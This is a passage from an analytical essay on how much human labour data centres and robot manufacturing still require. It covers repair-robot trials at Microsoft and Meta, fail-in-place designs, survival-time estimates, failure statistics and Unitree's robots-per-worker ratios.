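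The operator's business model explains part of the spread. Revelio Labs' *Not All Data Centers Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that colocation companies, which rent space to many customers, employ more than ten times as many people per square foot as hyperscalers such as Amazon and Google, which run data centers for their own services. This is partly because colocation companies need sales and customer-support staff on-site. Revelio Labs also projects that the 700 or so data centers now under construction in the US could bring 700,000 to 2.5 million on-site jobs, or roughly 1,000 to 3,600 per data center. That projection is hard to reconcile with a Georgia state audit, cited by the company Classet, which counted 5,471 permanent data-center operations jobs in the whole state in 2025.

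Staff per megawatt would be a more useful measure than staff per site, since power roughly tracks how much computing the staff keep running. For a 100-megawatt data center, Lightcast's range is equivalent to 0.5 to 4 people per megawatt. A one-gigawatt site with the same headcount would have a tenth as many people per megawatt. These ratios can fall because sites get bigger and racks get denser, so a decline wouldn't prove that robots had taken over any work.

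The crew on duty at any moment is smaller still. Filling one post around the clock takes about four workers, so a staff of 50 who all worked shifts would put only about a dozen people in the building at a time. Even without robots, a small group may already keep a very large amount of computing running.

### Microsoft's repair robots

Hong and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft Research, want data centers that can repair themselves. They adapted a scale of automation from the one that engineers use for self-driving cars:

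| Level | What machines do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Every task |
| 1 | Assist a technician | Operate the devices |
| 2 | Some specialized tasks | Supervise the robots or steer them from a distance |
| 3 | Whole tasks from start to finish | Provide limited supervision |
| 4 | Every repair in the data center | Oversee the site, if they wish, without entering the halls |

In 2024 the team was working on robots between Levels 2 and 3, and described a fully self-maintaining data center as many years away. They expected Levels 3 and 4 to be easier once they had reached Level 2. Waymo's slow progress on the last 1% of driving situations gives some reason to doubt that.

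The scale is also awkward as an indicator because Levels 1 to 3 describe how independently a robot does a particular task, while Level 4 requires robots to do all tasks. A data center could reach Level 3 for reseating transceivers while people still did every other repair.

The team built two prototypes. One is an arm with a narrow gripper that slides between cables, eases them apart and grips a transceiver without pressing on the fiber. The other is a cleaning machine. A technician or the arm plugs in a transceiver with its cable attached, and the machine separates them, photographs the end of each fiber, cleans whatever needs it and reconnects them. It can inspect eight fiber cores in under 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person. The full process, including the arm's part, takes a few minutes. If the machine can't confirm that a part is clean, it requests human help.

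Neither robot lays new fiber, so together they cover only the first two steps of the repair sequence. Hong and colleagues say the arm could eventually swap in spare transceivers too. One of the team's biggest problems was that large data centers use tens of different transceiver designs, and the part that a person or robot grips can differ in shape, material and stiffness.

*Robust Optical Transceiver Manipulation in Cluttered Cable Environments* (Sarantopoulos, Liu and colleagues, May 2025) reported how well a robot could reseat transceivers. The robot photographs the switch with two cameras and builds a three-dimensional model of the cables. Its motion planner lets the gripper push cables aside in certain directions, because avoiding every object, as most planners do, would leave no path to the target in a crowded rack. The planner then checks that only the right cable is within the gripper's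 grasp.

In 1,000 simulated scenes, the planner succeeded 92.6% of the time. On real equipment, the robot succeeded in 25 of 30 trials (83.3%). With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be from about 66% to 93%. The test was easier than working on many real racks because it involved a single row of cables with some free space between them. Most failures happened at the edges of the switch, where bundled cables crowd the ports.

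Small error rates also add up over a job with several steps. To have a transceiver cleaned, the arm must unplug it, load it into the cleaning machine, take it out and plug it back in. If the arm succeeded 95% of the time at each of those four steps, it would finish only about 81% of cleaning jobs without help.

Microsoft Research's *Future AI Infrastructure* page now describes broader aims, from assembling racks to decommissioning them, but the only robotics papers it lists are the two from 2024 and 2025. *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (July 2026) describes industrial cable routing and connector insertion as still largely manual, and data-center cabling as one of the most demanding cases.

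### The case against humanoids

Lee mainly watches humanoid robots, but Hong and colleagues don't think the human form suits most data-center tasks. Racks can be about 2.3 meters tall, and even skilled people struggle to remove heavy equipment at head height or above. The cables are so dense that technicians sometimes can't get a finger to the transceiver and pull on the cable instead. A gripper made for the job can reach into tighter gaps and disturb fewer neighboring links. Small robots with shared parts also cost less than one large robot, and an operator can add them gradually.

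If Hong and colleagues are right, robots could take over much of data-center repair while humanoids remained rare, and counting humanoids would miss this shift. But Lee worried that specialized machines need people to feed and fix them, and the Microsoft design doesn't remove that problem. Hong and colleagues acknowledge it when they say they don't want today's data-center technicians to become robot technicians.

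### Meta's trials

The most detailed public evidence from working data centers comes from Meta. In August 2026, *WIRED* used interviews with current and former Meta workers to reveal that the company was testing robots for hands-on maintenance. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) summarizes the findings.

At Meta's campus in Altoona, Iowa, two dual-armed robots from Watney Robotics have been practicing cabling since June 2025. They are slower than technicians, and people supervise them. Meta is also testing an arm from Kinova that turns servers off and on again. At the Prometheus data center in New Albany, Ohio, machines from ABB reseat components. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* compares a machine there to a scissor lift with a robotic arm. A much simpler device presses the power button on a Mac Mini.

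Other robots already work at several Meta sites, moving heavy racks and tracking inventory. The inventory robots can struggle with corners and cables. Meta is also testing them for spotting failed equipment, according to the technology site tbreak. But their grayscale cameras can't tell a red indicator light from a green one, so people still do some of the checks. Workers also complained about the time robots spend charging and having to move some of them between buildings by hand.

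Meta has acknowledged internally that its robots are not equipped for the intensive cabling in Nvidia's GB300 systems. This matters more for human physical leverage than the other limits, because GB300s are built for AI. If robots could maintain ordinary servers but not GB300s, their share of a company's technician work could rise while the company's AI systems needed technicians as much as before.

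The most widely repeated number from the trials is 80%. It comes from one Meta worker, who told *WIRED* that people in some roles might lose as much as 80% of their work if robots learned to swap cables well. TechRadar's summary turned this into a worry that robots could replace 80% of data-center technicians, which is a much larger claim. If the people in those roles worked a quarter of a site's technician hours and the robots succeeded, an 80% cut in their work would remove 20% of the site's total.

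Helen Oleynikova, the chief executive of Exclaim Robotics, told *WIRED* that there had been "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution". She has a commercial interest in the matter, because Exclaim has raised $4.95 million to build its own data-center maintenance robots (Oladimeji, 2026). Still, her description fits what is publicly known about Meta's repair robots, which remain in trials after more than a year.

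### Owning robots without using them for repairs

Other large operators have shown interest in repair robots, but there is less public evidence about their efforts. Google showed video of robots in one of its facilities at an industry conference, and Data Center Dynamics reported that it was testing them on hard drives and other equipment. Google has also advertised for a manager (*Robotics Automation Technical Lead Manager, Platforms Infrastructure*) to oversee the deployment of mobile robots and robotic arms that handle delicate hardware, as part of a strategy that includes liquid-cooled AI equipment. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has advertised for a robotics engineer to help it build data centers more efficiently. These postings show that the companies intend to deploy robots, but not how much work the robots do.

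Robots are easier to find in jobs that don't involve repair. Fortune (2026) reported strong demand from AI companies for four-legged robots that patrol data centers, film them around the clock and raise security alarms. In one construction pilot, a fleet of drilling robots made more than 90,000 holes in concrete floors, according to Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* (2026). Such robots could reduce the labor needed to expand AI's computing capacity, but not the labor needed to maintain servers already running.

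The technology research firm Gartner (2021) predicted that half of cloud data centers would deploy advanced robots with AI by 2025, making operations 30% more efficient. The 50% figure is a share of data centers, not of the work done in them, so a building with one patrol robot counts as much as a building where robots do every repair. The figure could reach 100% while people still did all the repairs.

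Gartner's examples of robot work include measuring temperatures, checking license plates and destroying old drives. None involves repairing a failed part and returning it to service. One of Gartner's four areas is AI software that helps staff manage IT systems, which doesn't require a robot.

In January 2026, Data Center Frontier predicted that inspection and patrol robots would spread through operating data centers within 12 to 24 months. It expected simple manual tasks in server halls to start moving from remote control toward partial autonomy within 24 to 48 months, or between early 2028 and early 2030. It described cabling and component swaps as still difficult. Robot software has improved quickly since then, so these dates may prove too late, but they apply only to basic tasks, not to a technician's whole job.

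### One month of work, computed three ways

Even with complete records, an operator could report very different shares for the same robots. The table below describes an invented month at a small data center, where robots restart servers and do some of the simpler network repairs.

| Task | Jobs | Hours a person needs per job | Jobs finished by robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a server | 400 | 0.25 | 400 |
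| Reseat a transceiver | 300 | 0.5 | 240 |
| Clean and inspect a link | 100 | 1 | 60 |
| Replace a transceiver or short cable | 80 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Replace a drive or other server part | 60 | 2 | 0 |
| Lay new fiber | 20 | 6 | 0 |
| Replace a switch | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Fix a coolant leak | 5 | 12 | 0 |
| Maintain electrical or cooling equipment | 25 | 30 | 0 |

If each job is one ticket, robots closed 700 of 1,000 tickets, or 70%. People would have needed 1,600 hours to do all the jobs and 280 hours to do the ones robots finished, so the robots' share of labor hours is 17.5%. Robots fully covered one of the nine types of task, or 11%.

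The ticket share is much higher because robots took the quick, common jobs. It is probably the easiest figure for a company to produce, since its software already creates the tickets, and it is also the most flattering. A company could truthfully announce that robots close 70% of its repair tickets while people do more than four-fifths of the work.

Counting tickets also credits robots with repairs that fail. Suppose a link stops working because its fiber has broken. A robot reseats the transceiver, but the fault comes back, and a robot cleans the link on a second ticket. The fault comes back again, so a technician replaces the transceiver on a third ticket and lays new fiber on a fourth. Robots have closed two of the four tickets without fixing anything. Counting each fault once, from its first ticket to a lasting repair, would avoid this.

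The share of task types comes closest to showing whether people are still indispensable, because it stays below 100% as long as any type of task requires a person. But it depends on how finely the operator divides the work. If the operator listed restarts of servers, switches and storage machines separately, robots would cover three of eleven types, and the share would rise from 11% to 27%.

Labor hours are harder to inflate this way, since splitting a task doesn't change how long it takes. But they depend more on which work the operator counts. Leaving out electrical and cooling maintenance would raise robots' share of hours from 17.5% to 33% but barely change their share of tickets.

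The hours share can also fall when a data center needs people less. The trade publication Capacity reported that Microsoft plans to use 3M fiber connectors that need less cleaning. If such connectors eliminated all the cleaning jobs in the invented month, people would work 40 fewer hours, but the robots' share would drop from 17.5% to about 15% because the robots would lose even more work.

### Supervised and remote-controlled work

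So far, the example counts a job as robot work if a robot finished it. But Meta's cabling robots have human supervisors and work more slowly than technicians, and both facts can change the result.

Suppose that in the invented month the restarts need no supervision, but a person watches every reseating and cleaning job from start to finish. If the robots take twice as long as a technician, people spend 360 hours watching them. The robots replace 280 hours of technician work in total, so people work 80 hours more than they would have without robots.

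A better measure compares the hours that people actually work with the hours they would have needed for the same jobs without robots:

$$S_{\text{net}} = 1 - \frac{L}{L_0}$$

*L* includes all the time people spend supervising, steering, rescuing and repairing robots. *L*₀ is an estimate, which the operator could base on the time technicians normally take for each type of job. In the example, *L* is 1,680 hours and *L*₀ is 1,600, so the net share is −5%. If one person could watch four robots at a time, supervision would take 90 hours and the net share would be about 12%.

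This formula works for *teleoperation*, in which a person controls a robot from a distance. If steering a robot through a repair takes as long as doing the repair by hand, the net share is zero. That is correct for human physical leverage as a whole, because the repair stops if the operator walks out. But local technicians could still lose leverage, because teleoperation would let a company replace striking workers in Iowa with people in another state or country.

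Supervision is harder to classify, because someone who steers a robot is necessary for the repair, while someone who only watches may be there as a precaution. If the watchers never had to step in, the company could withdraw them in a day, and the net share in the example would rise from −5% to 17.5% without any improvement in the robots. The company should therefore also report how many times people intervene per hundred jobs. A fall in that rate would be a sign that such a jump could come, even while the net share was still low.

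### The best version of the measure and its likely value today

The most useful measure would be the net share of labor hours at data centers that run AI, including electrical and cooling work and the hours of outside contractors. If contractors were left out, a company could raise its share by outsourcing repairs. AI sites need their own figure because an average over all data centers could be too low or too high for them. Older buildings pull the average down, and 27% of respondents to the Uptime Institute survey work in data centers more than 15 years old. But new AI racks have some of the most difficult cabling.

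Along with the net share and the intervention rate, the operator should publish a list of task types that robots have never completed without help. The list would show which jobs still give people leverage, even if those jobs take little time.

Only the operators have the records needed for most of this measurement, but outsiders can partly check it using job postings. A company that switched to teleoperated repair would need to hire people to control the robots, so postings for remote robot technicians would suggest that human work had moved elsewhere. A fall in all technician hiring per megawatt would be more consistent with a reduced need for human work. The Google and AWS postings are for engineers who develop and deploy robots, so they are an earlier sign than either of these.

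Meta's trial at Altoona allows a rough estimate of the current share. Suppose its two cabling robots each run for 100 hours a week at half a technician's speed. Together they would do 100 hours of technician work a week, equal to two and a half full-time jobs. If the campus employs 400 people, the top of Lightcast's range, that is about 0.6% of the labor. With a staff of 50, it would be 5%. Neither figure subtracts the time people spend supervising the robots, which could easily cancel the gain.

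The net share of hands-on repair done by robots at the large American operators is therefore probably below 1%. Counting robots that move racks, track inventory and patrol the halls might raise the share to a few percent, though that is a guess. The true figure could also be higher than outsiders can tell, since Meta's robots had been working on cables at Altoona for fourteen months before *WIRED* reported it.

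## How long a data center runs without repairs

Robots probably do less than 1% of the hands-on repair at large American data centers, and that share could stay low even if people stopped being needed. An operator can also reduce the need for technicians with a design called *fail in place*, which leaves broken parts where they are and lets spare capacity take over. If a data center could run for three years before anyone had to open a server, its server technicians would have lost most of their leverage even if robots did none of their work. Survival time, which is how long a facility keeps running after people leave, would reflect this change, but the robots' share of repairs would not.

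### Leaving broken parts where they are

Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, normally takes a server out of service when one part fails and leaves it off until a technician repairs it. *Hyrax* (Lyu, You and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that avoids many of these repairs. A typical cloud server has at least 24 memory modules, six solid-state drives and six fans, so it can usually run without one of them. When diagnostics trace a fault to one of these parts, Hyrax switches that part off and returns the server to service with slightly less capacity. It never switches off more than two parts of the same type in one server.

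Azure had used Hyrax for only a few months on some of its clusters, so the main results come from simulations of 66 clusters over six years. In the simulations, Hyrax cut server repairs by 50 to 60% while offering customers the same capacity. Server repairs take up about half of technicians' hours at Azure. If the avoided repairs take as long as the others, Hyrax would save 25 to 30% of technicians' hours, far more than Meta's robots appear to save.

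Lyu and colleagues also simulated technicians doing repairs in batches, at intervals of one to twelve months. A data center that runs well with yearly repair visits can already operate for up to a year without server repairs. An outsider could learn this from its maintenance schedule, without access to repair records.

Some failures still need a technician. For example, a server can't run without a working motherboard, and Lyu and colleagues judged that leaving all servers with such failures off permanently would lose too much capacity. Hyrax also doesn't reduce work on power, cooling or network equipment.

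AI servers are harder to run with missing parts, because training spreads one calculation over thousands of chips that have to stay synchronized. At Google, a failed component takes its whole machine out of service and can leave many others idle, according to *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026). AI companies therefore design their software to do without whole chips or servers. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta divides a training job into groups of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. When a GPU fails, only its own group stops. With about 100,000 GPUs, this raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%.

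Companies can also abandon broken chips while a model is answering users. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Huawei system that moves users' requests off a failed chip and resumes in about 10 seconds, compared with 83 seconds for a full restart. If the failed chip held the only copy of some part of the model, the system can run without that part. Losing one thirty-second of the model's specialized components barely reduced its accuracy. The method handles one failed chip at a time, so it wouldn't help if a whole room lost power.

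### How fast computing capacity would shrink

Suppose that a fraction $f$ of the working machines fails each month and nobody repairs any of them. The fraction of capacity left after $t$ months is

$$C(t) = (1-f)^t$$

and the number of months until half is left is

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-f)}$$

Li and colleagues put $f$ at 2 to 5%, citing IBM. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024), the source of these figures, reports that an average of about 2% of IBM's machines crashed each month over two years, with a worst case of 5%.

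| Machines lost each month | 90% left after | Half left after | Left after one year | Left after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (IBM's average) | 5 months | 34 months | 78% | 30% |
| 5% (IBM's worst case) | 2 months | 13.5 months | 54% | 5% |

The 34-month figure is the better estimate for IBM's cluster, because 13.5 months assumes that the worst case continues indefinitely.

A walkout might have no visible effect for the first few months. IBM keeps about 10% of its machines in reserve so that it can restart a training job at full size after a failure. Without repairs, that reserve would last about five months at the average failure rate. A job that needs a fixed number of machines would then stop, unless a person or an AI system reconfigured it to run on fewer. In the simulator *AIReSim* (2026), a job that runs out of servers stalls until some return from repair.

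In practice, $f$ varies. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) reports that machines that had failed before were more likely to fail again, even after repair, and were excluded from large training runs. If the least reliable machines fail first, the rest fail less often and capacity lasts longer than the formula predicts. Wear has the opposite effect, because fans, pumps and power supplies fail more often as they age.

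### Which failures need hands

IBM's 2% figure counts only failures that crash a machine, and most of these need physical work. The main cause of these crashes was failure of the board that holds the GPUs, followed by failure of the links between GPUs. In both cases IBM had to remove the machine from the cluster, and the vendor usually repaired or replaced it. IBM's own staff could replace failed memory modules.

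The 2% leaves out faults that slow a machine without crashing it. In one case, a faulty power card in a single server made a training job on 96 servers run almost three times slower. If faults like this count as losses, $f$ is higher than 2%. But the most common problem, a slow connection between a GPU and the rest of its server, rarely needs a technician. A reset, often a software restart, fixes it at least 95% of the time.

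More recent data come from Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which covers 504 Nvidia GPUs in 63 servers. Lablup, which makes software for managing AI clusters, recorded 17 failures in 55 days, equivalent to about 15% of the servers failing each month. That is more than seven times IBM's average. If every failure had permanently removed a server, the cluster would have lost half its servers in a little over four months.

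For ten of the 17 failures, however, the GPU's error code indicated a fix that requires no physical work, such as restarting the program, resetting the GPU or rebooting the server. Lablup mentions replacing only one GPU. If that was the only permanent loss, the monthly rate of permanent loss was just under 1%, and half the cluster would still have been working after about six and a half years. The true figure is probably in between, because a reset doesn't always fix the underlying problem. One server, for example, failed three times in six weeks.

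The cluster's main job also needed exactly 60 of the 63 servers. At IBM's average rate, the cluster would lose its fourth server after about three months. The job could then not restart in its existing form, even though 94% of the servers still worked.

Other estimates of the share of failures that a simple restart can fix vary just as widely. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites 22.7% across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, and 73% from a study of 256 GPUs. A remote hardware reset can fix some of the remaining failures, so not all of them need a technician.

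Even very simple repairs can require a technician. At Google, many failures may need only one component reseated. Wen and colleagues describe an AI system that works out which of a machine's 100 or more replaceable parts is faulty and tells the technician what to do. The system has reduced downtime by 16 to 18%. This is a small version of the arrangement Cotra imagined, in which people do physical tasks under an AI's direction. Because the system makes each technician more productive, a data center may need fewer of them, but it would still have to replace those who left.

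### What Meta's 419 interruptions show

Meta's experience training Llama 3, a family of AI models released in 2024, can make human work look rarer than it is. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. The job stopped unexpectedly 419 times, about once every three hours. Meta attributed 78% of these interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, but the job needed significant manual intervention only three times.

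Meta counted only the interventions needed to keep the training job going, so technicians may have made more than three repairs. Software can replace a faulty server with a healthy one and restart training from the last saved copy of the model. If a technician repairs the faulty server a few days later, that repair doesn't count as an intervention in the job. At IBM's average rate, about 70 of the roughly 2,000 servers in the run would have crashed during those 54 days.

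The 419 interruptions are not a count of repairs either, because some came from software bugs and one bad server can cause many interruptions. In a later Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations to seven servers. Finding the cause took from several hours to several days and required expertise rather than physical work.

Interruption rates also depend heavily on how well engineers know the hardware. The later Meta run had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, compared with about 3.8 for Llama 3. By then Meta had fixed some common faults and become quicker to isolate faulty GPUs. New chip designs cause far more interruptions at first. Microsoft Research's *SIGMA* (2025) reports an average of 5.52 disruptions a day on a cluster of just over 1,600 new AI chips, about seven times the Llama 3 rate per chip. Diagnosing and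 repairing the affected machines often took several days. A company that keeps buying the newest chips will keep facing these early failures, so its survival time may be shorter than that of a company with older hardware.

The three interventions are still evidence that a very large training job can run for weeks with little human attention as long as it has healthy spares. How long it could continue without technicians depends on how many spares there are and how quickly the job uses them up.

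### Two years on the seabed

Microsoft's Project Natick came closer to a removal test for servers. In spring 2018, the team filled a steel tube containing 864 servers with dry nitrogen, sealed it, and lowered it to the seafloor off Scotland's Orkney Islands. Nobody opened the tube for two years, so the team took failed servers offline instead of repairing them. After raising the tube in 2020, Microsoft reported that the servers had failed at one-eighth the rate of a control group on land.

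Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves its underwater data center* gives the counts behind that ratio. The underwater servers ran for two years without repairs, and six of 855 failed (0.7%), compared with eight of 135 on land (5.9%). Microsoft gives a slightly higher underwater total of 864, but the difference hardly affects the result.

A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but with only 14 failures in total, the land servers' true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.5 to 30 times the underwater rate.

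The cause of the difference is also unclear. Microsoft's team suspected that the servers lasted longer because nitrogen is less corrosive than oxygen and because there were no people to jostle the equipment. Tom's Hardware instead credits the nitrogen and the stable temperature of the sea. These conditions all changed together, so their effects can't be separated. In the comments on the article, one reader objected that the two groups might have had different hardware, workloads or built-in redundancy. Another replied that Microsoft would have kept the hardware similar if it meant the land servers to be a control. If the absence of people was an important cause, a data center without technicians would last longer than today's failure rates suggest.

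Natick is weaker evidence about AI servers, because even its land servers failed at a rate of only about 0.25% a month, while IBM's machines with GPUs averaged about 2%. If AI servers in a sealed tube failed at IBM's rate, only about 62% would still work after two years.

The tube also depended on people elsewhere, including those who maintained the Orkney grid that powered it. Microsoft expected to replace all the servers in an unstaffed data center about once every five years, so people would have done the work in occasional large batches. The company has since ended the project. Noelle Walsh, head of its cloud operations, said it had worked but added, "I'm not building subsea data centers anywhere in the world" (Tom's Hardware).

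### Three hours in Sydney

Cooling can fail far faster than servers do. In August 2023, a Microsoft cooling outage in Sydney began with a voltage dip. Five chillers, the machines that cool the water that carries away heat, stopped working, and the three staff on site could not restart them in time. Within about three hours, the affected halls were so hot that they had to shut down. Microsoft later increased the night team from three people to seven, at least temporarily.

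At IBM's average failure rate, it would take more than 8,000 times as long for half the servers to fail. Nearly all the servers in Sydney were probably in good condition, but they couldn't run without cooling. A data center's survival time is therefore set by whichever essential system fails first:

$$T = \min(T_{\text{servers}},\ T_{\text{cooling}},\ T_{\text{power}},\ T_{\text{network}})$$

The three hours at the Sydney data center were the time people had to respond after the chillers stopped, not the time the site could run without people. If everyone had left on an ordinary day, the halls would have kept running until the next event that needed manual intervention, and then for about three hours more.

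Suppose a data center has ten shared systems, such as chillers, pumps and switchgear, and each needs urgent human attention once every two years on average. If these events happen independently and at random, the first will come after an average of about two and a half months. Even at IBM's failure rate, about 95% of the servers would still be working at that point, so making them more reliable would add almost nothing to how long the data center could run.

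Spare equipment protects shared systems less than it protects servers because one event can disable several units at once. A data center with two spare chillers can tolerate two separate breakdowns, but perhaps not a voltage dip that stops five chillers at once. A loss of grid power also affects many units at once, and backup generators can cover it only until they break down or run out of fuel.

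The most useful improvement might be as simple as a better control system. If the chillers in Sydney had restarted automatically, nobody would have had to reach them. Such a change could greatly increase a data center's survival time without adding robots or improving the servers. To detect it, an operator would need to record every time a person had to touch a shared system to keep the data center running, and how long that work could have waited. An estimate based only on server failure rates would overstate the survival time.

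### Data centers in orbit

Orbital data centers are an extreme case of fail in place, because no technician can reach them. If nobody repairs anything, the robots' share of repair work is undefined (zero divided by zero), but survival time is still well defined. Solar panels would power the chips, and radiators would release their heat into space, so these data centers wouldn't depend on a local grid or a night crew. A failed pump or power converter could still disable a whole satellite.

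The first launches have been small. In November 2025, the startup Starcloud put a satellite with one Nvidia H100 GPU into orbit. Axiom Space launched its first two orbital data-center nodes in January 2026. Google plans to launch two prototype satellites carrying its own AI chips by early 2027. But in January 2026, SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to operate up to a million data-center satellites, far more than all the satellites ever launched.

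A fleet of one million satellites would need a lot of human work on the ground. If each satellite lasted five years, SpaceX would have to replace 200,000 a year, or about 550 a day. At fifty satellites per rocket, that would take about eleven launches a day. People would have to make the chips, assemble the satellites, and build and fuel the rockets, unless machines had taken over those jobs too.

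On land, leaving failed servers unrepaired ("fail in place") also shifts some leverage from technicians to the people who make and install new servers, though the shift is less obvious. A company with 100,000 AI servers that loses 2% a month and repairs none of them needs 2,000 new servers every month to maintain its capacity.

The remaining leverage also takes effect more slowly. If every launch crew went on strike, an orbital fleet would stop growing immediately, but the satellites already in orbit would keep computing. At IBM's average failure rate, they would take almost three years to lose half their capacity, although radiation or a shortage of propellant could speed up the decline. A fleet could therefore need a very large workforce to sustain it and still outlast any realistic strike.

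## Robots built per robot-building worker

Leaving broken servers in place shifts leverage from technicians to the people who make new ones. Repair robots would cause a similar shift, because robots wear out too and somebody has to build their replacements. If that work needs many people, they can limit how many robots exist. The simplest measure of this is the ratio

$$q = \frac{\text{robots built per year}}{\text{workers building them}}$$

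Building a million robots a year would take a million workers at a *q* of 1, but only a thousand at a *q* of 1,000. A determined company could replace a thousand workers during a strike. As *q* keeps rising, the number of workers stops limiting the supply of robots.

### Where the count of workers stops

If a company with 500 assembly workers ships 10,000 robots a year, *q* is 20 counting only those workers. They start from motors, castings and circuit boards that other companies make. If those suppliers employ 9,500 people on the parts, the total is 10,000 workers, and *q* is 1.

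The lower figure measures leverage better, because the assembly line would stop if the suppliers' workers stopped working. The higher one is also easy to inflate. If half of the 500 workers made motors, the company could dismiss them and buy identical motors from a firm that employed 250 people. Its *q* would rise from 20 to 40 without any automation.

Suppliers have suppliers too, so the count needs a rule for where to stop. *Embodied labor* is all the human work in a product, including that of suppliers and their suppliers. Economists calculate it from an input-output table, which records how much of each product goes into making every other product. Let *l* be the work that each product's own makers do per unit, *A* the table, and *λ* the embodied labor. The total work in a product is its own makers' work plus the total work in everything they use up:

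$$\lambda = l + \lambda A$$

Solving for *λ* gives

$$\lambda = l(I-A)^{-1} = l + lA + lA^2 + lA^3 + \dots$$

where *I* is the identity matrix, which plays the role of the number 1. The first term of the sum is the work of the product's own makers, the second is their suppliers' work, and the third is the work of the suppliers' suppliers. Each round eventually becomes so small that the sum settles on a fixed number.

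In the invented company, each robot takes 0.05 worker-years of assembly and one set of parts. Suppose making a set takes 0.76 worker-years directly and also uses up a fifth of another set, because the machines in the parts factories wear out. The rounds are 0.05, 0.76, 0.152, 0.03 and so on, which add up to 1 worker-year per robot. The ratio that counts everybody is 1/*λ*, so it is also 1.

Governments already publish tables of this kind. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) recounts how the economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project US steel demand in 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. The most recent detailed American table covers 402 industries, but it describes 2017, before companies made humanoid robots in any number. It records what each industry buys to use up during the year, while separate tables list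 the equipment and buildings each industry owns. A full count of embodied labor also has to include the work that went into that equipment and those buildings, in proportion to how fast they wear out, and the work of people abroad who make imported parts.

### What Unitree's filings imply

The Chinese company Unitree, the largest maker of humanoids, publishes enough detail to estimate *q*. Its prospectus for a stock-market listing, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (宇树科技, 2026), lists 516 employees at the end of 2025, 123 of them in production. That year Unitree built 5,716 humanoids and sold 23,037 four-legged robots, according to *宇树的610亿发行市值，多少属于机器人，多少属于人形故事* (陈, 2026). Dividing the total number of robots by the number of production staff gives a *q* of 234.

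That number leaves out most of the people on the assembly line. Orders grew faster than Unitree could hire, so in 2025 it paid contractors 68 million yuan (about $10 million) for workers to do the simpler assembly and testing, and some warehouse work and cleaning. If a contract worker costs 100,000 yuan a year, that money paid for about 680 people, more than five times the company's own production staff.

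Suppliers' workers also help build Unitree's robots, since the company buys most of its mechanical parts to order and outsources most of its circuit-board assembly and plastic molding. Its sales and profit margin imply that its products cost about 670 million yuan to make. If half of that eventually went to wages, again at 100,000 yuan per worker a year, it paid for about 3,300 workers, including Unitree's own production staff and contractors.

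| Workers counted | Number | Robots per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree's production staff | 123 | 234 |
| Production staff and contract workers | about 800 | 36 |
| Everyone at Unitree and contract workers | about 1,200 | 24 |
| Everyone at Unitree, contract workers and the supply chain | about 3,700 | 8 |

The last row depends on guesses about the average wage and the share of costs that goes to wages. Even so, the choice of which workers to count clearly affects the ratio more than any change Unitree could make to its assembly line in a year.

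Four-legged robots also raise the average number of robots built per worker because they are much simpler. 虎嗅's *宇树科技IPO过会，哪些大佬赢麻了？* (2026) gives production costs of about 62,200 yuan for a humanoid and 12,100 for a four-legged robot. On the same assumptions, a humanoid embodies about 0.31 worker-years of labor and a four-legged robot 0.06. One worker-year therefore yields about three humanoids or sixteen four-legged robots. With other plausible wages and wage shares, the estimate could range from 1.5 to 8 humanoids per worker-year.

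There is little sign so far that machines are taking over robot assembly. Unitree's spending on contract labor rose 3.5 times in 2025, while its sales revenue rose 4.3 times. The company plans to build automated lines and expects them to reduce its need for contractors. In its own factory, it has also begun testing an AI model that lets robots assemble the motors for robot joints.

### Closure

Engineers who study self-replicating factories use a related measure called *closure*, the fraction of its own parts that a system can make. Much of the early work came from a 1980 NASA summer study, published as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982). One team proposed a factory on the Moon that could mine, manufacture and repair its own equipment. According to NASA's abstract of the chapter, *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), the factory would build duplicates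 of itself, which could build more. At the time, self-replicating robots had "acid-tongued opponents as well as supporters", according to a description quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004).

The team defined a factory as having qualitative closure if it can make every type of part it contains, and quantitative closure if it can make enough of each. Proving closure would mean listing every part of every machine, down to the screws, washers and springs, and checking that the factory could make enough of each. Where it couldn't, the designers would change the factory and check again, because a machine added to fill one gap has parts that the factory must also make.

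Suppose a robot factory makes a fraction *c* of its own parts by weight and imports the rest. If people outside can supply *V* tons of parts a year, the factory can build at most

$$\frac{V}{1-c}$$

tons of robots. At 90% closure, ten tons of imports become 100 tons of robots. At 99% they become 1,000 tons. But output still stops when the imports do, and only at 100% does the limit disappear.

Weight can be a poor measure of closure, however. Unitree's G1 humanoid weighs about 35 kilograms. If its chips weighed 35 grams, a factory that could make everything except the chips would have 99.9% closure by weight but couldn't build a working robot without chips from fabs, which depend on their own workers.

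Closure and embodied labor measure different things. A factory complex that makes all its own parts but employs thousands of people has 100% closure and high embodied labor. If the complex instead employed nobody but depended on one imported bearing made by ten people, its embodied labor would be close to zero, yet those ten people could stop production. Human physical leverage over the supply of robots disappears only when the system has full closure and needs no human work.

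### Wear and repair

The number of robots built per worker also has to be weighed against how long they last. If a robot works for *T* years, a worker who builds *q* robots a year can keep *qT* of them in service. Repair reduces this. If each robot needs *m* worker-years of repair a year, the number of working robots that one person can sustain is

$$N = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{qT} + m}$$

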